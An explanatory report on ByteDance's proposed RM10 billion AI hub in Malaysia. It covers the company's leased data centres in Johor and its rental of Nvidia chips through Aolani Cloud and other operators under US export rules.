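# ByteDance's RM10 billion AI hub plan in Malaysia and its leased computing in Johor

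## What was announced in June 2024, and what was not

On 7 June 2024, Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, announced in a post that ByteDance proposed to invest about RM10 billion (US$2.1 billion) in an AI hub in Malaysia. He wrote that the company also intended to put an additional RM1.5 billion into data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, has its head office in Beijing's Haidian district, according to The Star's *ByteDance plans RM10bil investment in Malaysia for AI, says minister* (2024). It also trains its own AI models, which takes a great deal of computing power. "AI hub" was the minister's phrase, and neither he nor ByteDance published a list of what the RM10 billion would buy.

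### Data centres, leases and AI chips

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network lines that keep them running. The industry measures its size in megawatts (MW), the electrical power the site can supply to its equipment, because power tends to run out before floor space does. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about ten kilowatts, so one megawatt runs roughly a hundred such servers. Malaysia at the time had 189MW in operation and another 1.2 gigawatts in development, according to a count by the consultancy Cushman & Wakefield cited by the Asian property news site Mingtiandi.

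A company that wants this capacity can build and own the site, or it can sign a data-centre lease for space, power and cooling in a building that another company owns and runs. A tenant usually brings its own servers, but it can instead rent computing from a cloud operator, which owns servers and sells the use of them over a network. Under a lease, the landlord may pay for the building and a cloud operator for the machines, while the company named in the headlines pays rent and fees.

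AI chips are processors built to do very large numbers of simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. The American company Nvidia designs the ones in greatest demand. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues and enforces export controls, gave military uses as its main reason. The same chips that train a chatbot can help design weapons or process intelligence. BIS decides which chips need a licence largely by their total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

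In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad. By June 2024, therefore, neither ByteDance's head office in Beijing nor a subsidiary in Johor could buy H100s freely. The requirement did not cover remote access, meaning the use of a chip over a network by a customer who never holds it, and ByteDance has reportedly since rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), the US narrowed that route in November 2026 with a restriction that covers remote access as well as export.

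### The minister's post

Tengku Zafrul met Helena Lersch, a vice president of TikTok, in Singapore on 7 June and wrote about the meeting on X the same day. He learned of the RM10 billion proposal at that meeting, according to *ByteDance plans RM10 bln investment in AI, to make Malaysia regional hub* (2024), by the national news agency, Bernama. All later press reports of the sum rest on his written account of what she told him. He wrote in Malay, as Mingtiandi noted, so the English quotations are translations and vary a little. In Bernama's version, he expected the money to "certainly" help the country reach its economic target, while Latiff's Reuters story, *ByteDance plans $2.1 billion investment in Malaysia for AI, minister says* (2024), uses "undoubtedly".

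The fuller translations of the minister's post agree that the RM10 billion was a proposal. Bernama and Mingtiandi both call it a "proposed investment", and the telecoms outlet Mobile World Live, which translated more of the post than most, also quotes him, in translation, as writing that ByteDance "has proposed" it. Reporters' own opening lines went further than anything the minister wrote. Mobile World Live began its story by saying ByteDance had "set aside" the money, and the trade publication DCD said the company was expanding "as it spends" it.

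The RM1.5 billion was for a more specific project. Tengku Zafrul wrote that TikTok, through a local company called ByteDance System Sdn Bhd, had developed a data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor and planned to enlarge it to meet future needs. "Developed" overstates ByteDance's role. When the site opened in 2022, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) described ByteDance System as the anchor tenant of the building, which belongs to Bridge Data Centres. An anchor tenant is the customer whose long lease takes most of a data centre and supports the loans that pay for it. ByteDance was therefore expanding a tenancy, which makes it harder to say what its "investment" would consist of.

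### One sum or two

Accounts differ on whether the RM10 billion includes the RM1.5 billion for Johor. Latiff wrote that ByteDance would expand in Johor "as part of the deal" through an additional RM1.5 billion, which leaves open whether the deal totals RM10 billion or RM11.5 billion. Digital Watch's *ByteDance to invest $2.13 billion in Malaysia AI hub* used the verb "includes", which suggests that the smaller sum is part of the larger. Mobile World Live treated the RM1.5 billion as additional to the RM10 billion. Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Plans $2.1B AI Investment in Malaysia, Zafrul Says* (2024) kept the sums in separate sentences, with ByteDance "also" intending to expand in Johor. If the sums are separate, they total about US$2.45 billion at Latiff's exchange rate of RM4.688 to the dollar.

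The word "additional" is weak evidence here. The minister had just mentioned the existing data centre at Sedenak, so he may have meant in addition to whatever ByteDance had spent there. In Bernama's account he also seems to apply the word to the RM10 billion, where it can only mean in addition to the company's existing business in Malaysia.

The way he described the two amounts is better evidence, and it suggests they were probably separate. He gave each its own purpose, AI for the first and a larger data centre for the second, and he doesn't describe one as part of the other in any of the published translations. He gave no total, though. Other people added the two amounts to get RM11.5 billion.

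### What ByteDance left undisclosed

DCD reported that ByteDance had shared no details of the data-centre expansion, and said it had asked the company for comment. DCD guessed that ByteDance might take more space in the building where it was already the main tenant.

Neither the minister nor the company gave a start date, an end date, a figure for any single year or an estimate of jobs. The expansion was to be in Johor, but they gave no location for the AI hub beyond Malaysia. Nobody said whether the RM10 billion covered chips or, if it did, which chips and who would own them. Under the US licence rules of the time, ByteDance was unlikely to buy large numbers of Nvidia's best processors in its own name, so if the hub was to be built around them, someone else would have had to own them. "Hub" could equally have meant offices and engineers. Nobody mentioned a signed contract or an application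 for approval, so the public could not tell what, if anything, would bind ByteDance to the figure.

The least obvious omission is how ByteDance calculated its figures. If the RM1.5 billion was for construction, ByteDance would spend it within a few years. If it was rent on a ten-year lease, ByteDance would pay RM150 million a year, and could stop paying if the lease allowed it to leave early. The figure might also be the landlord's spending on a building for ByteDance, in which case the landlord could announce the same money as its own investment. The RM10 billion raises the same problem on a larger scale, because servers make up much of the cost of an AI data centre and a supplier may own them. Without knowing what the figures cover, nobody can check later whether ByteDance kept its word.

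### What Malaysia wanted from it

Tengku Zafrul tied the investment to a national target of raising the digital economy to 22.6% of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2025. Muhyiddin Yassin, then prime minister, had set the target in February 2021 at the launch of MyDIGITAL, a national plan for the digital economy that was also meant to create 500,000 jobs, according to The Star's *MyDIGITAL expected to create 500,000 jobs, contribute 22.6% to GDP by 2025* (2021).

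Malaysia had already reached this goal in 2020. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Information And Communication Technology Satellite Account* (2021) put the contribution of information and communication technology (ICT), including e-commerce in other industries, at 22.6% of GDP for that year. Officials use this measure for the digital economy. The pandemic had lifted the share from 19.2% in 2019. The statistics came out in October 2021, eight months after Muhyiddin had named the same percentage as a goal for 2025.

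Other ministers had given a higher figure for 2025. Bernama's *Digital economy able to contribute 25.5pc towards Malaysia’s GDP by 2025* (2022) reports that in March 2022 Mustapa Mohamed, then the minister in charge of the economy, forecast a digital economy share of at least 25.5% of GDP by 2025 and put the 2020 share at 22.6%. VietnamPlus' *Digital economy expected to contribute over 25% to Malaysia’s GDP by 2025* reports that Fahmi Fadzil, as communications and digital minister, repeated the higher figure in an August speech and put the share at that time at 23%. So when Tengku Zafrul wrote that ByteDance would help Malaysia reach 22.6%, he was using a target that the government had already met and replaced.

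The official share was 23.5% in 2023 and 23.4% in 2024, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Information and Communication Technology Satellite Account 2024* (2025). Xinhua's *Malaysia's ICT economy grows 5.6 pct in 2025* (2026) reports a share of 23.5%, or RM476.8 billion, for 2025. That was nearly one percentage point above the old target, two points below the newer one, and the same as in 2023, before ByteDance's proposal.

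The target explains why the minister welcomed ByteDance's money, but progress towards it is a poor test of whether the company invested, because the proposal was too small to change the share noticeably. Even if ByteDance had spent all RM10 billion in 2025 and every ringgit had counted as Malaysian value added, the share would have risen by only about 0.4 of a percentage point. The real effect would be smaller, since GDP excludes the value of imported goods and the servers in an AI data centre come largely from abroad.

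### The Google and Microsoft pledges

ByteDance's proposal was the third of its size in about five weeks. Microsoft (2024) announced US$2.2 billion for Malaysia over four years on 2 May 2024, and Google followed with US$2 billion on 30 May. The AI hub, at US$2.13 billion, falls between the two. ByteDance's total would be the largest of the three if the Johor expansion is additional to that sum, which is unclear.

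The American companies disclosed much more about their plans. Microsoft gave a time period for its investment and said it would cover cloud and AI infrastructure, AI skills training, a national AI centre and cybersecurity work. Google specified its first data centre in the country and a Google Cloud region, a cluster of facilities from which it sells computing to customers. In Google Cloud's *Advancing Malaysia Together* (2024), Ruth Porat, then chief financial officer of Google and its parent company Alphabet, called it Google's largest planned investment in Malaysia so far. That announcement also includes a supporting quotation from Tengku Zafrul, who was the only speaker when ByteDance's plan was announced.

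Google also took a step that reporters could verify in person when it broke ground in October 2024. Google (2024) forecast US$3.2 billion in economic benefit and 26,500 jobs by 2030, though these are the company's own projections and deserve caution. ByteDance's AI hub has had no comparable public milestone.

### No later figure for the plan

No approval, spending total or progress report under the plan's name has surfaced for 2025 or 2026 from ByteDance, MIDA or the minister's department, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI). MIDA's website carries Bernama's report of the June 2024 post, but that does not show that MIDA approved the plan. News coverage may have missed a parliamentary answer or a company statement.

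The silence is weak evidence that ByteDance dropped the idea, because Malaysian officials tend to discuss data centres as a sector. In November 2025, for instance, The Vibes (2025) reported a ministerial statement on electricity planning, water use and a data-centre task force that MITI co-chairs. Investment figures also cover the whole sector. An apparently sponsored article on the Reuters website gives RM50.3 billion of approved data-centre projects for the first half of 2025. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Totals this large could include ByteDance's RM10 billion under a landlord's or a cloud operator's name, and nobody outside the agencies could identify it.

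## The leased data centres in Johor

ByteDance's spending is hard to find in Malaysian investment figures partly because the company rents its data centres there. It also rents data centres in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that one internet company leases a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, which exceeds 24 gigawatts. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), a Russian trade report on their work, identifies the company as ByteDance. Renting in Johor was therefore normal for ByteDance, and its first landlord there began building in November 2021, eleven months before the US restricted AI chips.

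### How a data-centre lease works

The developer first needs land. At Sedenak, a subsidiary of Bridge Data Centres bought about 40 acres, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2022), the law firm that advised it. To get electricity and water in Malaysia, the developer then has to deal with the utility Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB) and several public agencies. In MIDA's *Bridge Data Centres And Bytedance Celebrate Grand Opening* (2022), the agency's chief executive, Arham Abdul Rahman, recalled chairing several meetings about power, land and water for the site.

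Developers sign for power in their own names, often long before anyone uses it. An industry source told Mustaffa that operators may reserve large amounts early to lock in the price, because the profit from later demand could exceed the penalty for unused power. These power contracts can also run longer than customers' contracts. DayOne, another Johor landlord, has a 21-year contract for 500MW of renewable energy, according to Southeast Asia Post's *DayOne Secures Over 1GW Renewable Energy in Malaysia in Landmark TNB Partnership*. Its customers typically sign for 10 to 15 years.

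Those customer contracts support the borrowing. Most of DayOne's are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for booked capacity even if it doesn't use it, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026). A bank can therefore count on the rent as long as it trusts the tenant to pay.

Bridge obtained US$2.8 billion in loans for its Malaysian operations in 2025 and was in talks to raise that to about US$6.6 billion, according to unnamed sources whom The Business Times (2026) cited in *Bain’s Bridge Data Centres seeks to upsize loan to US$6.6 billion*. DayOne raised RM15 billion in loans in 2025. Seven banks provided it with another RM15 billion in October 2026 to expand in Johor (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

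Once the financing is in place, the developer builds the space and hands it over with power and cooling. DayOne uses prefabricated modules and delivers in 8.5 to 12 months. The customer, or a supplier working for it, installs and runs the servers. DayOne maintains the building to an agreed standard of service and generally passes on the cost of electricity to the customer based on actual use.

The landlord pays for the land and the building, owes the debt, and loses money if construction runs late or the tenant leaves at the end of the term. In the first half of 2026, DayOne spent US$3.11 billion on land, construction and equipment, about six times its revenue, while its operations generated only US$14 million in cash (郑, 2026, *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*). The tenant avoids most of that spending but has to supply the servers. If it cannot get the chips it planned for, a take-or-pay contract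 still obliges it to pay for the empty space. The banks are exposed mainly to the tenant, because its default could stop most of a building's income.

### MY06 at Sedenak

Bridge's MY06 is the best documented of ByteDance's Johor sites. It is in Sedenak Tech Park in Kulai, a district north of the state capital, Johor Bahru. Bridge finished the first building in 314 days, using close to 400 modules made in China and assembled on site, according to *Bridge DC*, an entry in Baxtel's data-centre directory. It opened on 20 October 2022.

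The 110MW that DCD reported for MY06's opening is the planned capacity of the whole project. Bridge Data Centres' *Bridge Data Centes and Bytedance Celebrate Grand Opening* (2022) describes the opening as that of the first of three buildings. If the three are the same size, the first has about 37MW. ByteDance's share is also uncertain. Bridge named ByteDance as anchor tenant of the data centre, while The Straits Times' *Canada's La Caisse in talks for stake* (2026) applies the term only to the first phase. Neither company's opening statement gave the rent, the lease length or how many megawatts ByteDance took.

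Bridge, ByteDance's landlord in Johor, has changed owners while ByteDance has remained a tenant. Two industry veterans, Michael Foust and Kris Kumar, founded Bridge about ten years ago with the American investment firm Bain Capital. Bain merged it into Chindata, a Chinese operator, in 2019 and listed the combined company on Nasdaq a year later. ByteDance had long been Chindata's largest tenant, Mingtiandi noted, so in Johor it was renting from a subsidiary of an existing landlord. Bain took Chindata private in 2023, separated it from Bridge, and completed its sale to a Chinese consortium in January 2026.

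Bain kept Bridge and is now selling at least 40% of it. By mid-November 2026 the Canadian pension fund La Caisse was the leading bidder, according to unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times. Bain wanted a valuation of US$5 billion, but some bidders valued Bridge at US$4 billion. One source said Bridge was trying to broaden its customer base and had signed contracts with global technology companies.

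Bridge is also expanding beyond its first Johor campus. In 2024 it signed a deal with TNB to supply 400MW to MY07, a larger site at Ulu Tiram in Johor, and announced a 100MW project south of Kuala Lumpur (Caillavet, 2024, *Bain-Backed Bridge Data Centres Signs 400MW Power Deal for New Malaysia Facility*). Nothing published about either project names ByteDance as a tenant.

### Why the minister called it ByteDance's

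Malaysia's trade minister wrote in 2024 that ByteDance would expand "its data center facilities", in DCD's translation. Mingtiandi reported that the company "currently leases" a Bridge facility. Both refer to the same place. A large tenant controls the rooms it rents and what runs in them, so people in the industry often call such a site the tenant's data centre.

The trade press's description is more accurate, since Bain can sell a stake in Bridge without ByteDance taking part in the sale. If ByteDance left, Bridge would keep the building and look for another tenant. ByteDance's investment at MY06 would consist of rent, fitting-out and whatever servers it owns there.

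### DayOne, a second and probably larger landlord

DayOne began as GDS International, the overseas arm of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, and changed its name in January 2025. GDS now owns about 19.4% of it. DayOne applied for a US stock market listing on 5 October 2026, according to The Star's *DayOne Data Centers files for US IPO* (2026), and so had to disclose how much it relies on its biggest customers.

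郑 reports that one customer provided 69.4% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026. DayOne did not name the customer but described it as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. The news outlet The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as ByteDance. This is very probably right because the description fits few other companies, but neither DayOne nor ByteDance has publicly confirmed it.

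By September 2026 ByteDance had committed to rent 838MW from DayOne, mainly to deliver video and process online shopping, according to The Information's reporting as relayed by 凤凰网. That is more than seven times the full size of MY06, but the 838MW is spread across sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, and the Malaysian share is unpublished. The Malaysian part is probably in Johor, where DayOne has its two large Malaysian campuses, at Nusajaya Tech Park and Kempas Tech Park.

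Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), an estimate based largely on satellite images and company statements, puts the newer part of the Nusajaya campus at 50MW at the end of 2024, 240MW in January 2026 and 473MW in October. Epoch AI believes the site runs Nvidia chips but lists their owner as unknown. ByteDance may use much of this capacity, but DayOne has other customers, including the American software company Oracle, which provided about 15% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026.

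### What RM1.5 billion could build

Construction in Malaysia costs US$8 million to US$10 million per megawatt, according to figures from the research firm Arizton cited in *Southeast Asia is planning four times the data centre capacity it runs* (Stan, 2026). The RM1.5 billion that the minister mentioned for Johor was worth about US$320 million in June 2024. At Arizton's prices, that would build 32MW to 40MW, roughly one more building the size of those planned at MY06. This fits DCD's guess that ByteDance would take more space at the site, but the match could be a coincidence, and prices in 2024 may have differed from Arizton's.

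The same money buys much less capacity if it also has to pay for AI servers. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Nusajaya's 473MW at US$17.9 billion, or about US$38 million per megawatt, which must include the chips. At that rate, RM1.5 billion covers about 8MW, and the RM10 billion proposed for the AI hub covers about 56MW. Comparing this rate with the one without servers suggests that servers make up around three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, so whoever owns them would account for most of the investment.

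### Why Johor grew

Singapore was the region's established data-centre market, but it stopped approving new centres from 2019 to 2022 after a decade of building strained its land, water and electricity. Johor benefited most, gaining US$35 billion of investment, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The state is close enough for data to reach Singapore with little delay. DayOne sells the two locations together, with network connections in Singapore and cheaper land and power in Johor.

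Industrial electricity cost US$0.06 to US$0.09 per kilowatt-hour in Malaysia in 2025 and US$0.21 to US$0.24 in Singapore, Stan reports. At those rates, a site drawing 100MW all year would cost about US$105 million to US$158 million less to power in Johor than in Singapore. Landlords usually pass on the electricity bill, so most of that saving goes to the tenant.

Malaysian officials also made approval easier. MIDA and the country's digital economy agency ran a joint office for digital investors, and the Green Lane Pathway programme speeds up grid connections. Princeton Digital Group opened the first 52MW of its Kulai site less than 14 months after acquiring the land, according to Caillavet.

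Other Chinese companies followed. Alibaba opened two data centres in Johor in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). TechNode's *Tencent Cloud plans first Malaysian cloud region in Johor* (2026) reports that Tencent plans a region there with three availability zones, separate groups of facilities designed so that a fault in one does not stop the others. Both companies sell computing to outside customers, so they have a commercial reason to advertise where it is. ByteDance reportedly uses much of its rented capacity for its own apps, which may help explain why it publishes so little about its sites.

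Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects by November 2026, of which 55 were operating, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The trade minister, Johari Ghani, put their combined maximum demand at about 23,500MW, Mustaffa reports. That figure appears to assume that all 117 are finished and full, so it is a poor guide to present use. For Johor, the property consultancy JLL expects planned projects to raise capacity eightfold to 7,000MW, which implies that the state had somewhat under 900MW in mid-2026. Much of the planned capacity may never be built. In November 2025, builders had started on only about 700MW of the roughly 4,000MW planned in Johor.

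Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. This covers 86 projects and makes up 35.2% of all approved investment in the country. Mustaffa, writing for a Singapore newspaper, gives the figure as S$38.9 billion. Approval permits companies to invest, but they may spend the money over several years or not at all.

### Power, water and the neighbours

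A 50MW data centre can use as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200, according to Malaysia's central bank, cited by AsiaOne. At that rate, MY06 would use as much electricity as about 48,000 households and as much water as about 4,800 at its full 110MW. Actual use depends heavily on the cooling system and on how hard the servers work.

In February 2026, residents of southern Johor protested against a data-centre complex, the first such protests in Malaysia. The Straits Times has reported that people living beside other sites have complained of dust and noise. Chris Howard of JLL said that people support data centres in principle because everyone uses more data, but object to one nearby because they expect higher energy prices, heavy water use or an ugly building.

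The state government had already begun to set limits, tightening its vetting in 2024. Late in 2025 it banned two categories of data centre that can need up to 50 million litres of water a day, about 20 Olympic swimming pools. Developers must now show where their electricity will come from, and the state increasingly expects them to use renewable energy. Selangor, the richest state, has no ban but requires 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems. Ng Sze Han, who is responsible for investment there, said that data centres had historically "delivered limited spillover to the local economy". That criticism also applies to leased sites, where much of the money is spent on imported servers.

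Companies responded mainly with changes to their own water and power supplies. China's ZDATA said that its Johor centre uses only treated wastewater and that it was completing a renewable energy deal with TNB. Japan's NTT promised a closed cooling system, which reuses its water. Bridge said that solar energy provides more than half of the power for its Johor operations. Because solar panels produce nothing at night, Bridge is probably counting solar power bought over a longer period and relying on the grid after dark. Such purchases can reduce emissions, but they don't spare TNB the cost of the lines and power stations needed at night.

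Stricter rules may send some projects elsewhere. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property consultancy Savills, told reporters that interest in Thailand was already rising. But The Business Times reported that in September 2026 Thailand suspended construction of 49 data centres over their energy use, and that a loan of up to US$6 billion that Bridge wanted for a site there stalled around the same time.

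## How ByteDance rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia

A leased building gives ByteDance space and electricity but no chips, and since 2023 US rules have kept the company from freely buying Nvidia's best chips anywhere. On 12 March 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that ByteDance was working with a cloud operator called Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 B200 chips, which ByteDance would use over a network. Most other coverage of the deal, including the Reuters summary by Tanna and Christy, comes from that one article.

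Some headlines misdescribed the deal as a purchase. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026), for example, describes ByteDance renting computing power. Only a purchase needed a US licence at the time.

### Who owns the chips at each step

Nvidia, which designs the Blackwell-generation B200 chip, is an American company that BIS regulates directly. It supplies Aivres, a California-based company that assembles servers around Nvidia's chips. Noah Tan explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) that a sale to a company operating inside the US does not count as an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent.

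Aivres is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology group that the US Commerce Department put on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over allegations that Inspur supplied the Chinese military. Aivres itself is not on the list, according to *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). In 2025 the US extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies, then suspended the change as part of a one-year truce with Beijing.

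According to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, Aolani buys the finished servers from Aivres, and it owns and operates them. Sending the servers to Malaysia is an export, so BIS rules apply. But Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that such shipments typically needed no licence at the time. The rules still apply after delivery, so Aolani could not resell the chips to China, or to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, without US permission.

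The data centre's owner only rents out the space and has no claim on the servers. Nobody has publicly identified the building. Since July 2025, the Malaysian government has required a permit for US high-performance chips, to stop companies from sending them on to other countries.

ByteDance's engineers send data and programs to the servers over a network and get the results back. Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or have any claim to them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. If ByteDance ended the contract, it would keep its models and data, and Aolani would keep the hardware.

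### The size and cost of the cluster

Each of the 500 systems is a GB200 NVL72, a cabinet in which fast connections let 72 B200 chips work almost as one processor, for a total of 36,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal's sources put the hardware at more than US$2.5 billion, or at least US$5 million per system and US$69,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Each cabinet draws roughly 120 kW, so the cluster would need about 60 MW before cooling. The entire first building at MY06, ByteDance's leased site in Sedenak, probably can't supply that much.

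ByteDance would rent the chips instead of buying them, and its rent can be roughly estimated from another Chinese company's contract. Noah Tan reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider US$1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or US$80,000 per chip. At that price, 36,000 chips would cost ByteDance about US$2.9 billion over the life of the contract. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's computing for five to seven years, and over that length of time ByteDance would pay between US$410 million and US$580 million a year.

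The cluster's hardware would cost slightly more than the RM10 billion (US$2.1 billion) that ByteDance proposed for its AI hub in 2024, but no published source connects the two. The trade minister did not mention Aolani in 2024, and ByteDance has not described the cluster as part of that proposal.

### Aolani Cloud

Investors including K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture-capital firm, set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani is based in Singapore and is a tier-1 cloud partner of Nvidia, which gives it priority access to new chips. Since February 2025 it has leased servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware speculates, plausibly, that this smaller lease was a trial to see whether the arrangement worked technically and whether US regulators would object.

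Aolani told The Wall Street Journal that it was operating about US$100 million of hardware. The new cluster would cost at least 25 times as much, so Aolani almost certainly needed outside money. Tom's Hardware said it was unclear who was funding the expansion. It also cited a report that someone had already made initial payments, but did not identify the payer.

Nvidia may be helping Aolani finance its later purchases. In September 2026, Aolani (2026) announced a collaboration with Nvidia that includes revenue sharing and "credit support", and said the collaboration would unlock financing. This probably means that Nvidia will guarantee some of Aolani's debts in return for a share of the rental income. Aolani gave no sums and did not mention ByteDance.

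Aolani told Reuters that it follows all applicable export controls and aims to serve multiple companies across Asia and globally. Tom's Hardware wrote that leasing to ByteDance is probably Aolani's main business. A young company could have one very large customer and still plan to serve others. ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### Why the arrangement was lawful

US chip rules at the time depended on where a chip went and who acquired it. Sellers did not ordinarily need a licence to send B200s to Malaysia, and Aolani was not headquartered in China. According to TechSpot, the rules therefore allowed a non-Chinese operator in a permitted country to buy the chips and sell access to them as a cloud service. ByteDance was also not on the Entity List or the separate US list of military end users.

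In guidance published on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it treated buying chips differently from renting them. Some Chinese companies had reportedly been acquiring advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a source in the chip supply chain who put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. BIS reminded sellers that its 2023 licence requirement covered those subsidiaries. But it did not tell data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips already in place, and ByteDance could still rent from Aolani.

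Nvidia, which had a large sale at stake, said that "the export rules allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" by design, and that selling to those clouds would bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the US. It also said that its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before it receives any products. In its headline, Tom's Hardware presented this as Nvidia having no objection to the deal. That is a fair reading, but the statement concerns clouds in general and does not confirm the customer or the number of chips.

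Noah Tan offers some independent support for Nvidia's view that the gap was deliberate. Tan argues that BIS could have restricted foreign clouds by attaching conditions to export licences, and had probably refrained because it did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. Such conditions would have had little effect in Malaysia, though, because most shipments there needed no licence. The US rule of November 2026 closed much of the gap.

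### What ByteDance wanted the computing for

The Wall Street Journal reported that the chips are for AI research and development outside China and for meeting growing demand for AI from ByteDance's customers around the world. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has sizeable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. It runs more than a dozen AI apps, including the chatbot Dola and the video creator Dreamina. In January 2026 the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz counted five ByteDance products among the world's 50 most popular consumer AI apps.

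Research and development includes training, in which engineers run a very large amount of text, images or video through a model and adjust its internal numbers slightly after each batch, often for weeks. The chips must constantly exchange results, so they work best close together with fast connections. Their distance from the app's users hardly matters, so a company can train a model in Malaysia for use anywhere. Noah Tan writes that ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models.

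After training a model, ByteDance needs chips to run it for customers. Answering a chatbot question or generating a video takes far less computing than training, but requests keep coming and users are waiting for the results. The total computing needed therefore grows with the number of users, and an operator can spread the work over many sites.

The reported uses of the Aolani cluster do not include TikTok's recommendations. The recommendation system uses stored data about users and videos to score a large number of videos for each user, then picks the ones that person is most likely to watch. Each score takes much less computing than a chatbot's answer, but the system must produce enormous numbers of them within a fraction of a second.

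That difference now matters legally because the November 2026 rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An outsider would struggle to tell which work a server is doing, because an NVL72 cabinet can both train and run large models, and ByteDance could switch between the two without moving any equipment. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run.

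The cluster would be large enough to train new models. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Noah Tan considers enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. ByteDance's cluster would have nearly 16 times as many. Tan may be overestimating how many chips are needed, since the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 less powerful Nvidia chips.

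### Whether Aolani received the chips

No company has confirmed that the 36,000 chips arrived. The March report described a plan, and The Standard's summary gives the cost "if the plan goes through". Aolani's later announcements suggest it grew quickly, but they do not quite match the reported deal.

In September Aolani said it would deploy 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of over 48,000. That implies about 26,000 before the addition, 10,000 fewer than ByteDance's cluster alone was supposed to have. The new chips are Blackwell Ultras, a later model than the B200, so they are probably not the missing part of the order. Aolani may have received only some of the B200s by September, or the companies may have reduced the order.

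Even 26,000 chips would be a big increase. In March, Aolani had US$100 million of hardware, equivalent to perhaps 3,000 H100s with their servers, so it must have added or ordered more than 20,000 chips in six months. ByteDance's cluster is the most likely explanation, although Aolani may have found other customers and may be counting chips it has not yet installed.

Aolani also had a commercial reason to limit ByteDance's share of its chips. Nvidia had said it would not sell to cloud operators that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). If Aolani had 48,000 chips and rented 36,000 to ByteDance, that share would be 75%. It is unclear how strictly Nvidia applied the limit or whether it covered existing contracts.

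The location is also uncertain. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that Aolani had committed to about 80MW in Malaysia in 2026, which would be enough for all 500 cabinets. Aolani had also signed letters of intent, which are usually non-binding, for up to 500MW more, to begin operating in the second half of 2027. Xinhua names no sites. Johor is a reasonable guess because most of Malaysia's new capacity is there, but the cluster could be near Kuala Lumpur. Official records may never show the location because, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, companies in this business rarely name their Chinese clients.

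### ByteDance's other rented clusters

ByteDance had rented Nvidia chips abroad before it dealt with Aolani. Data Center Dynamics, citing The Information, reported that ByteDance used Oracle's servers inside the US. The Wall Street Journal reported that early in 2026 the company was also negotiating for access to over 7,000 B200s in an Indonesian data centre.

The cluster in Norway is the best documented because the chips' owner, the British cloud operator Nscale, applied for a US stock market listing. Nscale rents 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Glomfjord to Spring, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, or about US$24 million of US$33 million. Nscale also gives ByteDance access to chips in Iceland.

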